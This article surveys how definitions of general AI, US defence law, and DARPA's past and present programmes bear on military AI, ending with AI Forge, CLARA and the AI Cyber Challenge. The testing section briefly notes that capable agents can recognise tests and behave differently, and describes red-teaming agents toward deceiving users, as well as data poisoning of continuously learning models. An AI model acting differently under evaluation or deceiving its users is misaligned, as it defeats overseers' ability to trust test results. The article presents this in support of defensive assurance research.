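# Defence contractors, states and the competition to build general AI

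## What general AI means, and who funds and builds it

General AI (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) means an AI system that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a skilled human. Definitions differ in how much they require, and no existing system meets all of them. Military research funders, especially the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) in the United States, treat progress toward general AI as a matter of national strength. But the most general systems come from private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build them mainly for civilian customers. A state that wants general AI for its armed forces therefore has to get it from such companies or build it itself.

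The United States and China are the two main competitors. Arguments about their competition are often confused from the start because officials, engineers and legislators use the same words for very different machines.

### From narrow AI to superintelligence

A narrow AI system does one kind of task. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, could only play Go. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the same model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry. A model stops being a frontier model when better ones appear, even though it is as general as before. A bill that Representative Greg Casar introduced in the House in September 2026 would instead set a fixed threshold, generally defining an "advanced" system as one whose training took at least 10²⁵ computing operations, according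 to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The amount of computing used in training is only an indirect guide to what a model can do.

General AI would be more capable than today's frontier models but less capable than superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. People disagree about how far general AI is from either.

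In 2023 Google DeepMind proposed a scale for grading general AI, called Levels of AGI, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). The scale rates breadth and performance separately. A general system is "competent" if it performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, "expert" at the 90th, "virtuoso" at the 99th, and "superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. AlphaGo rates as virtuoso but narrow. The general systems of about 2024 reached only the lowest grade, "emerging". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the scale has only two values for breadth, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts their proposal for five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. With only two values, it is hard to classify a tool that handles a dozen kinds of staff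 work and nothing else.

### How the definition moves the date

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) counts a system as AGI only if it matches or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental skills and its proficiency in them. The paper uses tasks from human test batteries to test AI models in ten domains of mental ability. These domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which grew out of a century of psychological research. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores are a better guide to the pace of improvement than to current ability.

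The models' abilities were more uneven than the totals show. They did well on tasks that depend on knowledge and badly at some basic functions, notably storing new long-term memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that the systems in the 2025 study fail this definition, however strong they are in other areas, because it requires parity across the whole profile of abilities.

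A US Senate bill, U.S. Congress' *S. 2604* (2025), sets a looser standard, covering systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". The word "most" leaves room for a system with a serious gap. Suppose, for illustration, that developers reach adult level in nine of the ten domains in 2028 and solve memory in 2034. General AI would then arrive in 2028 by the Senate bill's definition, but in 2034 by that of Hendrycks and colleagues. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a still stricter definition, which requires an AI to outperform the smartest humans at everything the human mind can do. General AI in that sense is close to superintelligence, and it cannot arrive earlier than general AI in the milder senses. Two forecasters can therefore disagree by years about when AGI will arrive while expecting the same technical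 progress.

Some researchers reject human ability as the standard for general AI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. That would avoid the dispute over which adults and which tasks to use for comparison. It would suit a military buyer less well, since a commander mostly needs to know what a system can do when it is deployed.

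Even an agreed definition would not settle whether a system counts as general AI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) finds that existing tests miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also points out that Hendrycks and colleagues, who use a well-educated adult as their standard, do not state whether a system qualifies if it performs only when a person prompts it. For an army, this is the difference between an assistant that a staff officer has to prompt and a system that runs unattended.

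### General AI in US law

Senator Mike Rounds introduced S. 2604 in July 2025 to create a steering committee on AGI at the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which since September 2025 has also called itself the Department of War). His definition of AGI is vague in other ways besides the word "most". Because it includes the word "potential", a system might qualify before it has done the tasks. "Human intelligence" could mean that of an average adult or of a specialist, and the definition includes no test. It does clearly exclude narrow systems "designed for specific tasks in defined domains".

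Congress enacted a version of the committee in December 2025, without Rounds's definition, in section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual defence law. The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), uses the phrase "artificial general intelligence" four times without defining it. It defines only "artificial intelligence", using the definition from the defence act for fiscal 2019, and "innovation ecosystem". The Pentagon is therefore legally required to plan for general AI but can decide for itself what the term means. The committee may conclude that general AI is near or already here if it adopts something like Rounds's wording, but it could conclude from the same models that the department has years to prepare if it uses the well-educated-adult standard.

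### "Super intelligence" as a federal word

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump told federal agencies, in Executive Order 14434, to write "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* prints the order in full. The order gives the older term "super intelligence" a new official meaning, the definition of AI already in title 15 of the US Code. Spam filters and AlphaGo both meet that definition, which Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* summarises as covering any machine-based system that pursues objectives set by humans and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting a real or virtual environment.

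Trump's stated reason was how the old word sounds. "It's not artificial. It's very powerful," he told an audience that day, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Hindustan Times attributes the change to AI's worsening reputation with the American public.

The order could later have legal effects through one provision, in which Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days (until 28 November) to propose a new federal definition that Congress might adopt. Only Congress can change the statutory definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains, and the order does not say whether the proposal will be made public. Until Congress acts, only the vocabulary changes. Simkins (2026), in *A 'super' rebrand*, describes a Navy memo that requires the new term in everything from operation orders to wargame documents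 but keeps the existing wording wherever the Navy cites a statute. The Marine Corps told its personnel that "SI" covers the same technologies as the old term and that the rules on security, acquisition and responsible use have not changed, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*.

The Pentagon followed on 13 November by renaming its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. The office gets AI tools to military users. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) quotes its head, Cameron Stanley, on "decisive military superiority across every domain". The announcement included a new logo and web address but no new capability, and promised that existing programmes, solicitations and partnerships would continue uninterrupted. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization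 linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) states that the new name reflects no technological milestone, and that academics and companies still use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems beyond human level. Vincent found one practical change for the worse: the office's redesigned website names only two officials, and Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who directs the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI command platform.

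Bills before Congress use "superintelligence" in its ordinary sense, though for now "super intelligence" in an agency memo may mean a spam filter. Casar's bill and a Senate counterpart from Bernie Sanders, both from less than a week before the order, would ban artificial superintelligence. The Standard reports that the ban would cover AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Neither bill has become law.

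### Funders, defence contractors and frontier developers

DARPA, the best-known military research funder, runs no laboratories of its own. It uses its budget from Congress to pay universities and companies to attempt high-risk research. A DARPA project can succeed by showing once that something is possible, even if no soldier ever uses the result. The Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem* groups DARPA with the office that Stanley now runs, in one set of organisations around the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael. Stanley's office puts existing technology into service rather than funding research.

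A defence contractor makes most of its money by selling weapons, software or services to armed forces, which pay it to deliver something that works to their requirements. Palantir Technologies, which built Maven, is one such contractor for the Pentagon, although it also has a large civilian business. Much of the work is routine. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* mentions an $821 million order that the Pentagon placed with Accenture Federal Services in July 2026 for its War Data Platform, covering data operations, tool integration, cybersecurity and a service desk. Such spending can make AI far more useful to a headquarters, but it doesn't make the underlying models more general.

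Frontier developers train those models. Their money comes from investors and from sales to a very wide range of customers, including the military, so a model that can do more kinds of work is worth more to them. When the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its platform for generative AI tools, in December 2025, the first frontier model on it was a government version of Google's Gemini, as Adnkronos' *Usa, il Dipartimento della Guerra porta Gemini di Google in trincea* reported. Google had developed Gemini as a general product, and the Pentagon bought access to it.

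The label "military AI" covers the output of all these organisations, so a large defence budget for AI is weak evidence that a state is close to general AI. Most of the money may go on integration, or on research that isn't aimed at general AI.

### Three systems against the definitions

Three kinds of system that armed forces use or want show what the definitions can separate.

| System | Senate bill S. 2604 | Well-educated adult, from Hendrycks and colleagues | Official "super intelligence" |
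|---|---|---|---|
| Program that flies a fighter jet | No | No | Yes |
| Command platform that contains language models | Doubtful | No | Yes |
| Frontier model working as an agent | Arguable | Not in the 2025 tests | Yes |

DARPA has already used an AI program to fly a modified F-16. Such a program may eventually outfly every human pilot, but it will still be narrow because, like AlphaGo, it does only one kind of task. The danger a system poses is a separate question from how general it is.

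A command platform such as Maven is harder to judge, because one headquarters may use it for dozens of purposes. Most of that range comes from ordinary software, such as maps, data feeds and lists, that engineers designed for known tasks. Only the platform's language models can handle requests that nobody planned for, so the platform is no more general than those models.

An agent is a model that plans a series of steps and carries them out with software tools, for example by searching files, writing code and running it. A frontier model working as an agent is the only one of the three systems whose status depends on the definition. People who consider it general AI can cite the words "potential" and "most" in the Senate bill, and sceptics can cite the gaps in the 2025 profile. The answer under the official federal term is the same in every row, so the term doesn't distinguish these systems.

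### Three questions inside the word "realistic"

People who ask whether military general AI is realistic may want to know whether anyone can build general AI soon. The evidence on this technological question is what the best models can do and how quickly they improve. The answer also depends on how general AI is defined, as the invented dates of 2028 and 2034 illustrate.

Whether a military programme could build general AI depends largely on whether a defence ministry can assemble money, computing power and skilled staff on the scale of a frontier developer. It might be unable to do so even if a company built general AI next year. That could matter less than it seems, because the state may still be able to buy general AI or compel a company to hand it over.

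Or they may be asking whether armed forces could trust general AI in use. That requires assurance, which is evidence gathered beforehand that a system will behave as intended in the conditions where it will be used. High scores on cognitive tests do not provide this evidence, because in use an enemy will try to deceive the system, communications will fail, and the data will look unlike anything in training. Testers of the fighter program at least know what its job is and can fly it repeatedly in the situations it is likely to meet. They cannot list those situations for a general system, because its appeal is that users can set it tasks nobody had thought of during testing.

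## Strategic surprise and DARPA's earlier attempts at machine intelligence

DARPA says it researches AI partly to build systems that soldiers can trust to make life-or-death recommendations. It also wants to prevent "strategic surprise", an unexpected breakthrough by an adversary, and to create surprises of its own, Matt Turek, deputy director of the agency's Information Innovation Office, said in March 2024, according to ASDNews' *DARPA Aims to Develop AI, Autonomy Applications Warfighters Can Trust*. By then, about 70% of DARPA's programmes were using AI, machine learning or autonomy in some form.

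An advance is a strategic surprise if the other side did not foresee it and cannot quickly counter it. An unexpected missile that existing defences can shoot down does not qualify. The standard example of a strategic surprise is Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. The United States founded DARPA, then called ARPA, four months later.

Preventing a strategic surprise is easier than causing one, because an agency only needs people who know a field well enough to recognise a rival's advance and copy or counter it. To cause a surprise, the agency has to make the advance first and stay ahead long enough to matter, which is difficult when much of the work takes place in universities that publish their results.

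### The argument for funding research early

The case for spending money on this basis has four premises:

1. A breakthrough is possible.
2. A rival could reach it first.
3. A state that came second would take a long time to catch up.
4. Early research would shorten that time.

If all four hold, a state should fund research before it knows whether the breakthrough will come, for much the same reason that people buy insurance. Even if general AI is decades away and a hostile state is unlikely to build it first, some spending would still make sense if the loss from coming second were great enough. Doubt on either point mainly reduces how much the state should spend.

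How long a follower would take to catch up depends on what holds it back. A new idea can reach another country through a published paper or a single engineer who changes jobs, but chip factories and data centres take years to build.

For general AI, the weakest premise is that early research shortens the delay, because it assumes that a funder can pick, years ahead, which research will matter. A state that backs the wrong method gets little protection for its money, and the right method may come from companies with no interest in defence. DARPA has been making such choices since the 1960s, so its record can be used to test this assumption.

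### Licklider and the first Information Processing Techniques Office

DARPA moved into computing partly because the Air Force had a surplus computer. In 1961 the agency took over the machine, a large backup for an air-defence system, and started a research programme on command and control. The following year it hired J. C. R. Licklider, an experimental psychologist, to run what became the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO). Licklider had argued in a 1960 paper that people and computers would soon form a partnership able to think as no human brain ever had. He wanted machines to help people think rather than to do without them.

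DARPA commissioned the main history of this work, *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), but later withdrew the book's funding, and the historians never had complete access to the agency's records. The book describes an office with a handful of staff who knew the researchers personally and could approve a proposal in weeks. Most of the money went to a few universities, chiefly MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, with very few conditions. Allen Newell, an AI pioneer at Carnegie Mellon, recalled that his group told the agency in general terms what it planned and then did what it thought right. This arrangement left other universities short of money, and because the office recruited from the circle it funded, people with different ideas found it hard to get a hearing.

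The office wanted computers that responded to their users at once and shared their resources. It got time-sharing, which let many people use one machine, along with early computer graphics and the ARPANET. DARPA's *ARPANET* (2020) traces the network to Licklider and dates its first signal, from the University of California, Los Angeles to the Stanford Research Institute, to 29 October 1969. Roland and Shiman add that IPTO built the network without military demand for it, and that its planners expected people to share computing power, but users mostly wanted e-mail. The armed forces later asked for links to tanks, ships and aircraft. Robert Kahn and Vint Cerf then designed the protocols that joined separate networks and became the basis of the internet.

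AI was slower to pay off, and in the 1970s politicians lost patience. A 1970 law confined the Pentagon to research with a direct military application. Congress repealed it a year later, but the Pentagon continued to follow it. George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, asked what was new about every project and how to measure its success. He cut funding for speech research when it missed its targets. The share of IPTO's money going to basic research fell from about 60% at the start of the 1970s to 42% in the 1980 budget.

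### The Strategic Computing Initiative

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year programme to build a "Fifth Generation" of computers with human intelligence. The United States was ahead of Japan in nearly every part of computing. But Japanese firms had already taken markets from American makers of cars and consumer electronics, and were threatening to do the same in memory chips.

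Kahn, by then the director of IPTO, believed that chips, AI software and computers with many processors working in parallel were all ready for large advances. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, saw that President Reagan's defence build-up could pay for them. Neither man was much worried about Japan, but according to Roland and Shiman the Japanese threat did most to win Congress's support for the programme. Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher who had long received IPTO money, warned in a 1983 book with Pamela McCorduck that Japan was about to dominate AI, and then repeated the warning in testimony. A senior congressional staff member told Cooper that the $50 million he was requesting for the first year was too little. Feigenbaum may well have been sincere, but the people best qualified to judge such a threat are often those who stand to receive the money, and officials have few other experts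 to ask.

The October 1983 plan budgeted about $600 million for a first phase, and by 1993 DARPA had spent just over $1 billion. Kahn wanted to build up the underlying technology and see what uses emerged, but Cooper insisted on products that politicians could picture. The Army got robotic vehicles, the Air Force a "pilot's associate" and the Navy battle-management software, according to *Computer technology* in Issues in Science and Technology. Cooper expected these projects to drive the research, so their engineers had to start work before the technology they needed existed.

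All three relied on expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, usually in the form "if this, then that". A typical expert system of 1983 had about 2,000 rules and could apply 50 to 100 of them a second. The plan called for the Army's vehicle to use 6,500 rules and apply 7,000 a second. Its vision system would need to run 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, while existing machines could run 30 to 40 million. The computer also had to draw less than a kilowatt.

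In a 1984 review for the Pentagon, two senior engineers doubted that AI was as ready as DARPA's plan claimed. They were Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers, and Robert Everett, president of the research company MITRE. Brooks feared that able young scientists would waste years on problems nobody could yet solve. DARPA had already started by then, and the engineers' objections appeared deep inside a generally favourable report.

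### What the three projects delivered

| Project | Aim in 1983 | What engineers achieved | What proved useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Land Vehicle | Cross 50 km of open country at up to 60 km/h, scout a target and report back | Driving on a test road | Research on self-driving vehicles |
| Pilot's Associate | Advise a fighter pilot on navigation, tactics and mission plans during flight | Simulator demonstrations | Components, and experience in making expert systems work together |
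| Naval Battle Management | Assess enemy and friendly forces, propose operations and explain them | Two working expert systems | Planning and analysis for the Navy |

Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, built the land vehicle, a windowless box on eight wheels. In May 1985 it covered a kilometre of road near Denver in just under 18 minutes, slower than walking pace. DARPA called this a hundred times faster than any earlier autonomous vehicle. Progress then became much harder. Shadows, road repairs and, in autumn, low sun glittering on pebbles in the tarmac made the camera images hard to interpret. One road-following program had worked in the laboratory, but outdoors it calculated that the road folded back underneath itself. Roland and Shiman also blame the schedule of public demonstrations. Under pressure not to fail in front of Congress and the press, Martin Marietta chose safe methods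 that met the next target, and had little time to test the riskier work of university researchers.

DARPA cancelled the vehicle. Carnegie Mellon carried on with its own, cheaper van. One of the van's successors, a car, steered itself most of the way from Pittsburgh to San Diego in 1995. In 2005, five driverless vehicles finished a 212-kilometre desert course in a DARPA prize race, following a route the organisers supplied. This was close to the driving goal in the 1983 plan, though without the scouting mission.

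The Pilot's Associate came closer to working. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes a March 1988 demonstration in which Lockheed's system dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan and advised the pilot on evading an attack. The system needed 180 minutes to compute 30 minutes of flight. The planners had expected this and were counting on faster computers, which did arrive. A second demonstration in 1989 also went well, but the system never entered service.

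Only the naval project produced something its intended users kept. Its developers set up a test room near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii and fed it the same data the headquarters received. Experienced officers tried each version and asked for changes. The Navy also wrote the requirements itself, whereas on the other projects DARPA had largely guessed what the service involved would want.

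Results elsewhere in the initiative were just as uneven. Speech recognition met or exceeded its goals, but researchers failed to produce a general expert system that could be adapted to any subject. A later addition, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), began scheduling the movement of troops and supplies in 1991. Roland and Shiman report a claim that DART's help in the Gulf War justified everything the initiative had spent on AI. The claim is hard to check because it depends on what the war would have cost without DART.

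By the late 1980s DARPA's managers had turned from machine intelligence to very fast computers for scientific calculation, and the initiative ended in June 1993 almost unnoticed. Japan's Fifth Generation had not overtaken the United States, whose lead in AI and software had grown over the decade. Roland and Shiman partly credit the initiative for this, along with chip makers, Microsoft and the entertainment industry. Some of the initiative's own supporters thought the Japanese had been on the wrong track from the start. If so, the surprise Congress had feared would not have come even without the American programme.

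### An assistant, common sense and a fighter

In 2003 DARPA returned to Licklider's idea of a machine helper with a programme called Personalized Assistant that Learns. SRI International, a research institute in California, led its largest project, which aimed to build an office assistant that would learn its user's habits on the job and help with e-mail, meetings and planning. The researchers built a prototype for a limited range of office work. SRI then spun off a company, Siri, to make a consumer version, and Apple bought the company in 2010. The early Siri was narrower than the assistant DARPA had wanted. It understood the kinds of spoken requests its engineers had prepared for, such as finding a restaurant, and learned little from its user.

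AI Next, a campaign of more than $2 billion that DARPA announced in September 2018, had the more general aim of building systems that could grasp context and adapt to new situations. It included Lifelong Learning Machines, a programme from the previous year on neural networks' tendency to lose an old task when they learn a new one. Its teams found ways to reduce this forgetting, mostly in simulations. The problem is still serious, since the models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested in 2025 were weakest at storing new long-term memories.

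Machine Common Sense, another part of AI Next, tried two routes to everyday knowledge. One group of researchers worked on systems that would learn about objects and people as infants do, and another on systems that would learn from text and answer written questions. DARPA had chosen an important problem, but private companies soon had the most success with the written part. They achieved much of what the second group was attempting by training large language models on enormous amounts of text, without aiming at common sense in particular.

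DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme had a much narrower focus, close-range air combat. It was mainly a study of trust in machines, and DARPA chose dogfighting because pilots know it well and can judge how a machine performs. In August 2020 a program from a small company, Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five rounds of a simulated dogfight. The program had exact information about its opponent's position, which no aircraft has in combat. AI programs first flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in December 2022. In September 2023 the jet manoeuvred against an F-16 with a human pilot, but DARPA did not publish who won. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A and could take control at any time.

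The testing procedure may be the lasting benefit. Over 21 flights, the engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, and each change had to be safe before the next flight. This work is useful evidence about how to assure a program with one known job, but much weaker evidence about how to assure a general system.

### Why the narrow results lasted

A general system needs all its parts to work together, while a by-product may need only one. If a system has five parts, each with an independent 70% chance of success, all five will work only about 17% of the time, but at least one is almost certain to. The Strategic Computing Initiative followed much the same pattern. Poor computer vision alone was enough to rule out the land vehicle as planned, while speech recognition was useful even though the Pilot's Associate never reached pilots.

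Narrow tools also have users who can say what is wrong with them. A fleet planner can tell fairly quickly whether a program makes planning easier, and if it doesn't, the developers can fix it. Nobody could test Kahn's stated goal, a "broad base of machine intelligence technology", in this way.

The computers of the 1980s were probably also far too weak for the initiative's general aims. The review *ARPA and SCI* argues that many of its goals were premature, perhaps because of bottlenecks that coordination could not have removed. Roland and Shiman cite an estimate that the human brain performs 10¹⁸ operations a second. The initiative aimed for machines that ran about 10¹⁰ instructions a second, a hundred million times fewer. Estimates for the brain vary enormously, and an operation is not the same as an instruction, but even a much lower estimate would leave a wide gap.

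DARPA's planners did not foresee that much of the later computing power would come from the personal computer market. Personal computers were just going on sale when Kahn drew up his ideas, and most of his colleagues looked down on the machines. Competition in that market eventually funded far more research than the initiative's billion dollars did. Brooks foresaw this in 1984, when he advised the Pentagon to rely on small, powerful computers that commercial demand was already improving. His advice counts against the premise that early defence research shortens the delay, at least where a large civilian market is working on the same technology.

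Any list of DARPA's successes is also biased, because people remember the famous projects. Roland and Shiman put the agency's failure rate at perhaps 85%, which is reasonable for a funder of risky research. But an agency that starts enough projects will end up with a few famous ones, so Siri is weak evidence that DARPA can pick successful projects in advance.

### The case that DARPA built the field

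Defenders of this funding can reply that its main value was always the research and training it supported, not the demonstration projects. IPTO was a leading source of money for American computer research through most of the 1960s and 1970s, and it kept AI research going when there was little to sell. It paid for laboratories and for graduate students, who went on to train others. DARPA (2026) invoked this legacy when it gave the name IPTO back to its information office in May 2026.

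Kahn had wanted the Strategic Computing Initiative to do the same for a new generation. Roland and Shiman count its support for research infrastructure among its clearest successes. One example is MOSIS, which began shortly before the initiative and later received its support. A student could design a chip, send the design over the network and receive the finished chip within weeks. Without such a service, only people at large companies could easily have tried out their own designs.

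Bowen's *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* compares the initiative unfavourably with the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee developed with almost no financial support while the initiative spent huge sums on AI. Bowen wonders what might have happened if the money had gone to networking. But he acknowledges that DARPA paid for much of the early research behind the internet, which the web runs on. The comparison mainly shows that the two projects' budgets were a poor guide to how much they achieved.

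The field-building argument is strongest for the 1960s, when few others would have funded the research. In the 1950s the federal government supplied about two-thirds of American spending on computer research. By 1979 its share was 15%, so the field depended on it less, although Roland and Shiman point out that companies did less of the basic research.

This history supports a modest version of the premise about early research. DARPA repeatedly failed to pick the right approach to machine intelligence, but it helped train people who could work on whichever approach turned out to work. These people help a country respond to a rival's breakthrough. They are less useful for surprising a rival, because they publish, change jobs and found companies, and the agency that paid for their training has no special claim on what they build.

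## What DARPA funds now and why it leaves frontier models to industry

DARPA leaves frontier models to private companies and pays for research that it expects those companies to neglect. Its director, Stephen Winchell, told a conference in May 2026 that the agency was not trying to compete with the developers, Zoldi reports in *Is Your Tech Vision Crazy Enough?*. He wants it to work on what commercial AI cannot or will not do, such as running a thousand times faster, using far less power, or providing mathematical proof of how a model will behave. One obvious reason is that DARPA's whole portfolio, from blood substitutes to satellites, comes to about $4 billion a year, far less than the largest AI companies invest.

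The policy predates Winchell. In late 2023, DARPA published answers from officials in its information office to questions from researchers seeking funding. The office did not plan to work on models that handle pictures and sound as well as text, or on ways to add new information to a language model, because it expected companies to do both soon. It was considering multi-level security, which lets one system handle data at several levels of secrecy without leaks between them. The officials admitted they had no perfect way to predict what industry would do, or when.

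This is close to Frederick Brooks's 1984 advice to the Pentagon to let commercial demand improve the computers. *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) describes a recent example, a programme from February 2026 called CLARA. Companies usually add a logic-based reasoning program to a language model as an extra. CLARA's researchers are to build the two together, so that a person can check the system's conclusions the way they would check a proof.

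### AI Forge and the "strategic gap"

The largest test of the policy is AI Forge, which DARPA announced on 1 June 2026. DARPA runs the programme with the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the federal standards agency. In January 2026 the organisers brought together eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. The participants agreed on a list of research problems. The list now has 15 problems, and DARPA intends to revise it every six months.

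DARPA's guide for applicants, *AI Forge*, argues that a "strategic gap" has opened between commercial AI and military needs. A military system may have to act faster than people can supervise it, connect to old equipment and pass strict certification, all where mistakes can be fatal. Solving these problems brings no quick profit, so companies invest little in them. Matthew Marge, the programme's manager, says in the slides for his talk *Frontier AI for National Security* (2026) that "the market will not solve this organically."

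That argument is only partly convincing. Several frontier developers have their own teams studying how models work and how to secure them, and banks and hospitals also want to know when a model will fail. *AI Forge* (2026), DARPA's announcement of the programme, makes the more careful claim that these problems are not industry's "primary focus". The case for public money is strongest where few civilian customers face the same conditions, such as jammed communications, classified networks or an enemy who plants false data. Elsewhere, DARPA may be paying for work that companies would have done a little later.

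The eight companies also helped to choose the problems. They know better than anyone what they are not working on, but they gain if the public pays for research they would otherwise have to fund. On its *AI Forge* page, DARPA offers them national-security credibility, a role in shaping how the government verifies AI, and help from university researchers. In return, they contribute computing power, credits for using their models, and advice on which projects to select.

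Universities do the research. They apply through a forum run by Riverside Research, a nonprofit, and each may submit one proposal per round. In a launch letter reproduced in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, Marge mentioned projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more. The first round had a limit of $1.5 million for a year's work, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, the company that operates the forum's website. Teams should release their results under open-source licences, so Chinese laboratories will be able to use them as freely as American companies can.

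Nearly 130 universities and other academic institutions answered DARPA's first request for information. DARPA took this as proof of nationwide demand for the programme, though offers of research money tend to draw many responses. According to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*, the first round has closed, but the website shows no active projects or published results, so the programme can't be judged yet.

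DARPA sorts the 15 problems into three areas of research, which it calls thrusts:

- **Interpretability** aims to make a model's behaviour and decisions understandable to the people who use it.
- **Control** covers techniques for building AI systems that reliably do what people intend.
- **Adversarial robustness** aims to keep a system working while an enemy is deliberately trying to mislead or corrupt it.

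One of the robustness problems shows how DARPA divides the work with industry. In 2023 it left companies to work out how to add new information to a model. It now wants universities to protect models that learn continuously, because an enemy who can influence the incoming data could gradually corrupt such a model. DARPA accepts this risk on the grounds that periodic retraining may be too slow in a war.

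### Interpretability that predicts failures

Most ways of explaining a model's decision only show what went along with it. Suppose a model sorts vehicles in drone pictures into military and civilian. A common method highlights the parts of a picture that seem to have mattered, and it highlights the road under a lorry. The model may have relied on the road, or the road may just happen to appear in most pictures of civilian lorries. DARPA wants researchers to identify the internal mechanism that causes the answer, and then to use it to forecast mistakes. For the lorry, that could go as follows:

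1. Researchers find a pattern of activity inside the model that appears whenever a picture contains a paved road.
2. They suppress the pattern and leave everything else alone. If the answer changes from "civilian" to "military", the pattern was helping to cause it.
3. They predict that the model will mistake military lorries on paved roads for civilian ones.
4. They test the prediction on new pictures, including some with dust, damage or poor light.
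5. If it holds, they build a warning that tells the operator when the road, rather than the vehicle, is driving the answer.

The prediction makes this useful to an army. Researchers can test whether they have understood the model by checking whether a forecast was right, whereas a plausible explanation for a mistake is easy to invent afterwards.

University researchers have done this on a small scale. It is harder in large models, partly because several mechanisms may produce the same answer, so that suppressing one changes nothing. A mechanism identified in the laboratory may also behave differently under stress, or shift while the system is running.

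Access could be another obstacle. The forum's first round provided models through the cloud rather than on the universities' own machines. Cloud customers can usually see only the answers from a company's model, but this research requires examining its internal workings. Teams may have to study open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine, and then show that their findings also apply to closed models.

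### Tests whose results carry over to missions

DARPA's Matt Turek has complained that current benchmarks often fail to predict how well a system will work in the real world (FedScoop, *DARPA's Matthew Turek on tackling cyber threats with AI language models*). A typical benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers. The model may have seen some of the tasks in training, and nothing it does in one task changes the next. Capable agents can also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently.

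In AI Forge, DARPA wants tests that respond to the agent and interfere with it. For example, testers would put an agent that plans supply convoys in a simulated campaign where its decisions have consequences, so that a lorry it sends north is not available in the south a day later. They would then repeat the campaign with a single change, such as a broken radio link or a false report of a destroyed bridge. Since nothing else differs, they can attribute any drop in performance to that change. They would keep generating new scenarios so that the agent could not have learned the answers, and have a hostile team try to make it deceive its users or drift from its goal.

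None of this shows that the results carry over to the field. To find out, testers have to write down what they expect the agent to do in a field exercise, run the exercise and compare. If agents that do well in the simulation do badly in the field, the simulation is missing something important.

Rare disasters are the hardest failures to test for, because average scores hide them. If an agent fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, its chance of getting through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who want to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p* therefore need about 3/*p* trials without a failure. That means 300 trials for a rate of 1 in 100, and 30,000 for a rate of 1 in 10,000. The trials also have to resemble the mission, and an unpredictable enemy makes that especially hard. DARPA hopes to estimate such risks by searching for the conditions that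 make failure likely, rather than waiting for failures to occur by chance. It treats the results as part of the case for using a system, along with interpretability, monitoring and limits on what the system can do.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA had already tried building on commercial models in the AI Cyber Challenge, a prize competition that ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams had to build systems that find and repair security flaws in open-source software, on which power plants and much other infrastructure depend. An official explained in 2023 that a study had found unadapted ChatGPT roughly as good at this as specialised tools. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the competitors access to their models. The entries could improve as the models did, and DARPA did not have to train any models itself.

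The organisers planted flaws in copies of real programs. Each team's system combined language models with ordinary software-analysis tools and worked without human help once a round began. It had to prove that a flaw existed by producing an input that triggered it, then write a patch that removed the flaw without breaking the program. A working patch earned more points than a discovery, quick answers earned more than slow ones, and wrong submissions reduced a team's total.

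Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. Their systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied patches for 11. The average cost per task was about $152. According to DARPA's *About the Information Processing Techniques Office*, a team led by the Georgia Institute of Technology won the $4 million first prize, and DARPA has released the finalists' systems as open source.

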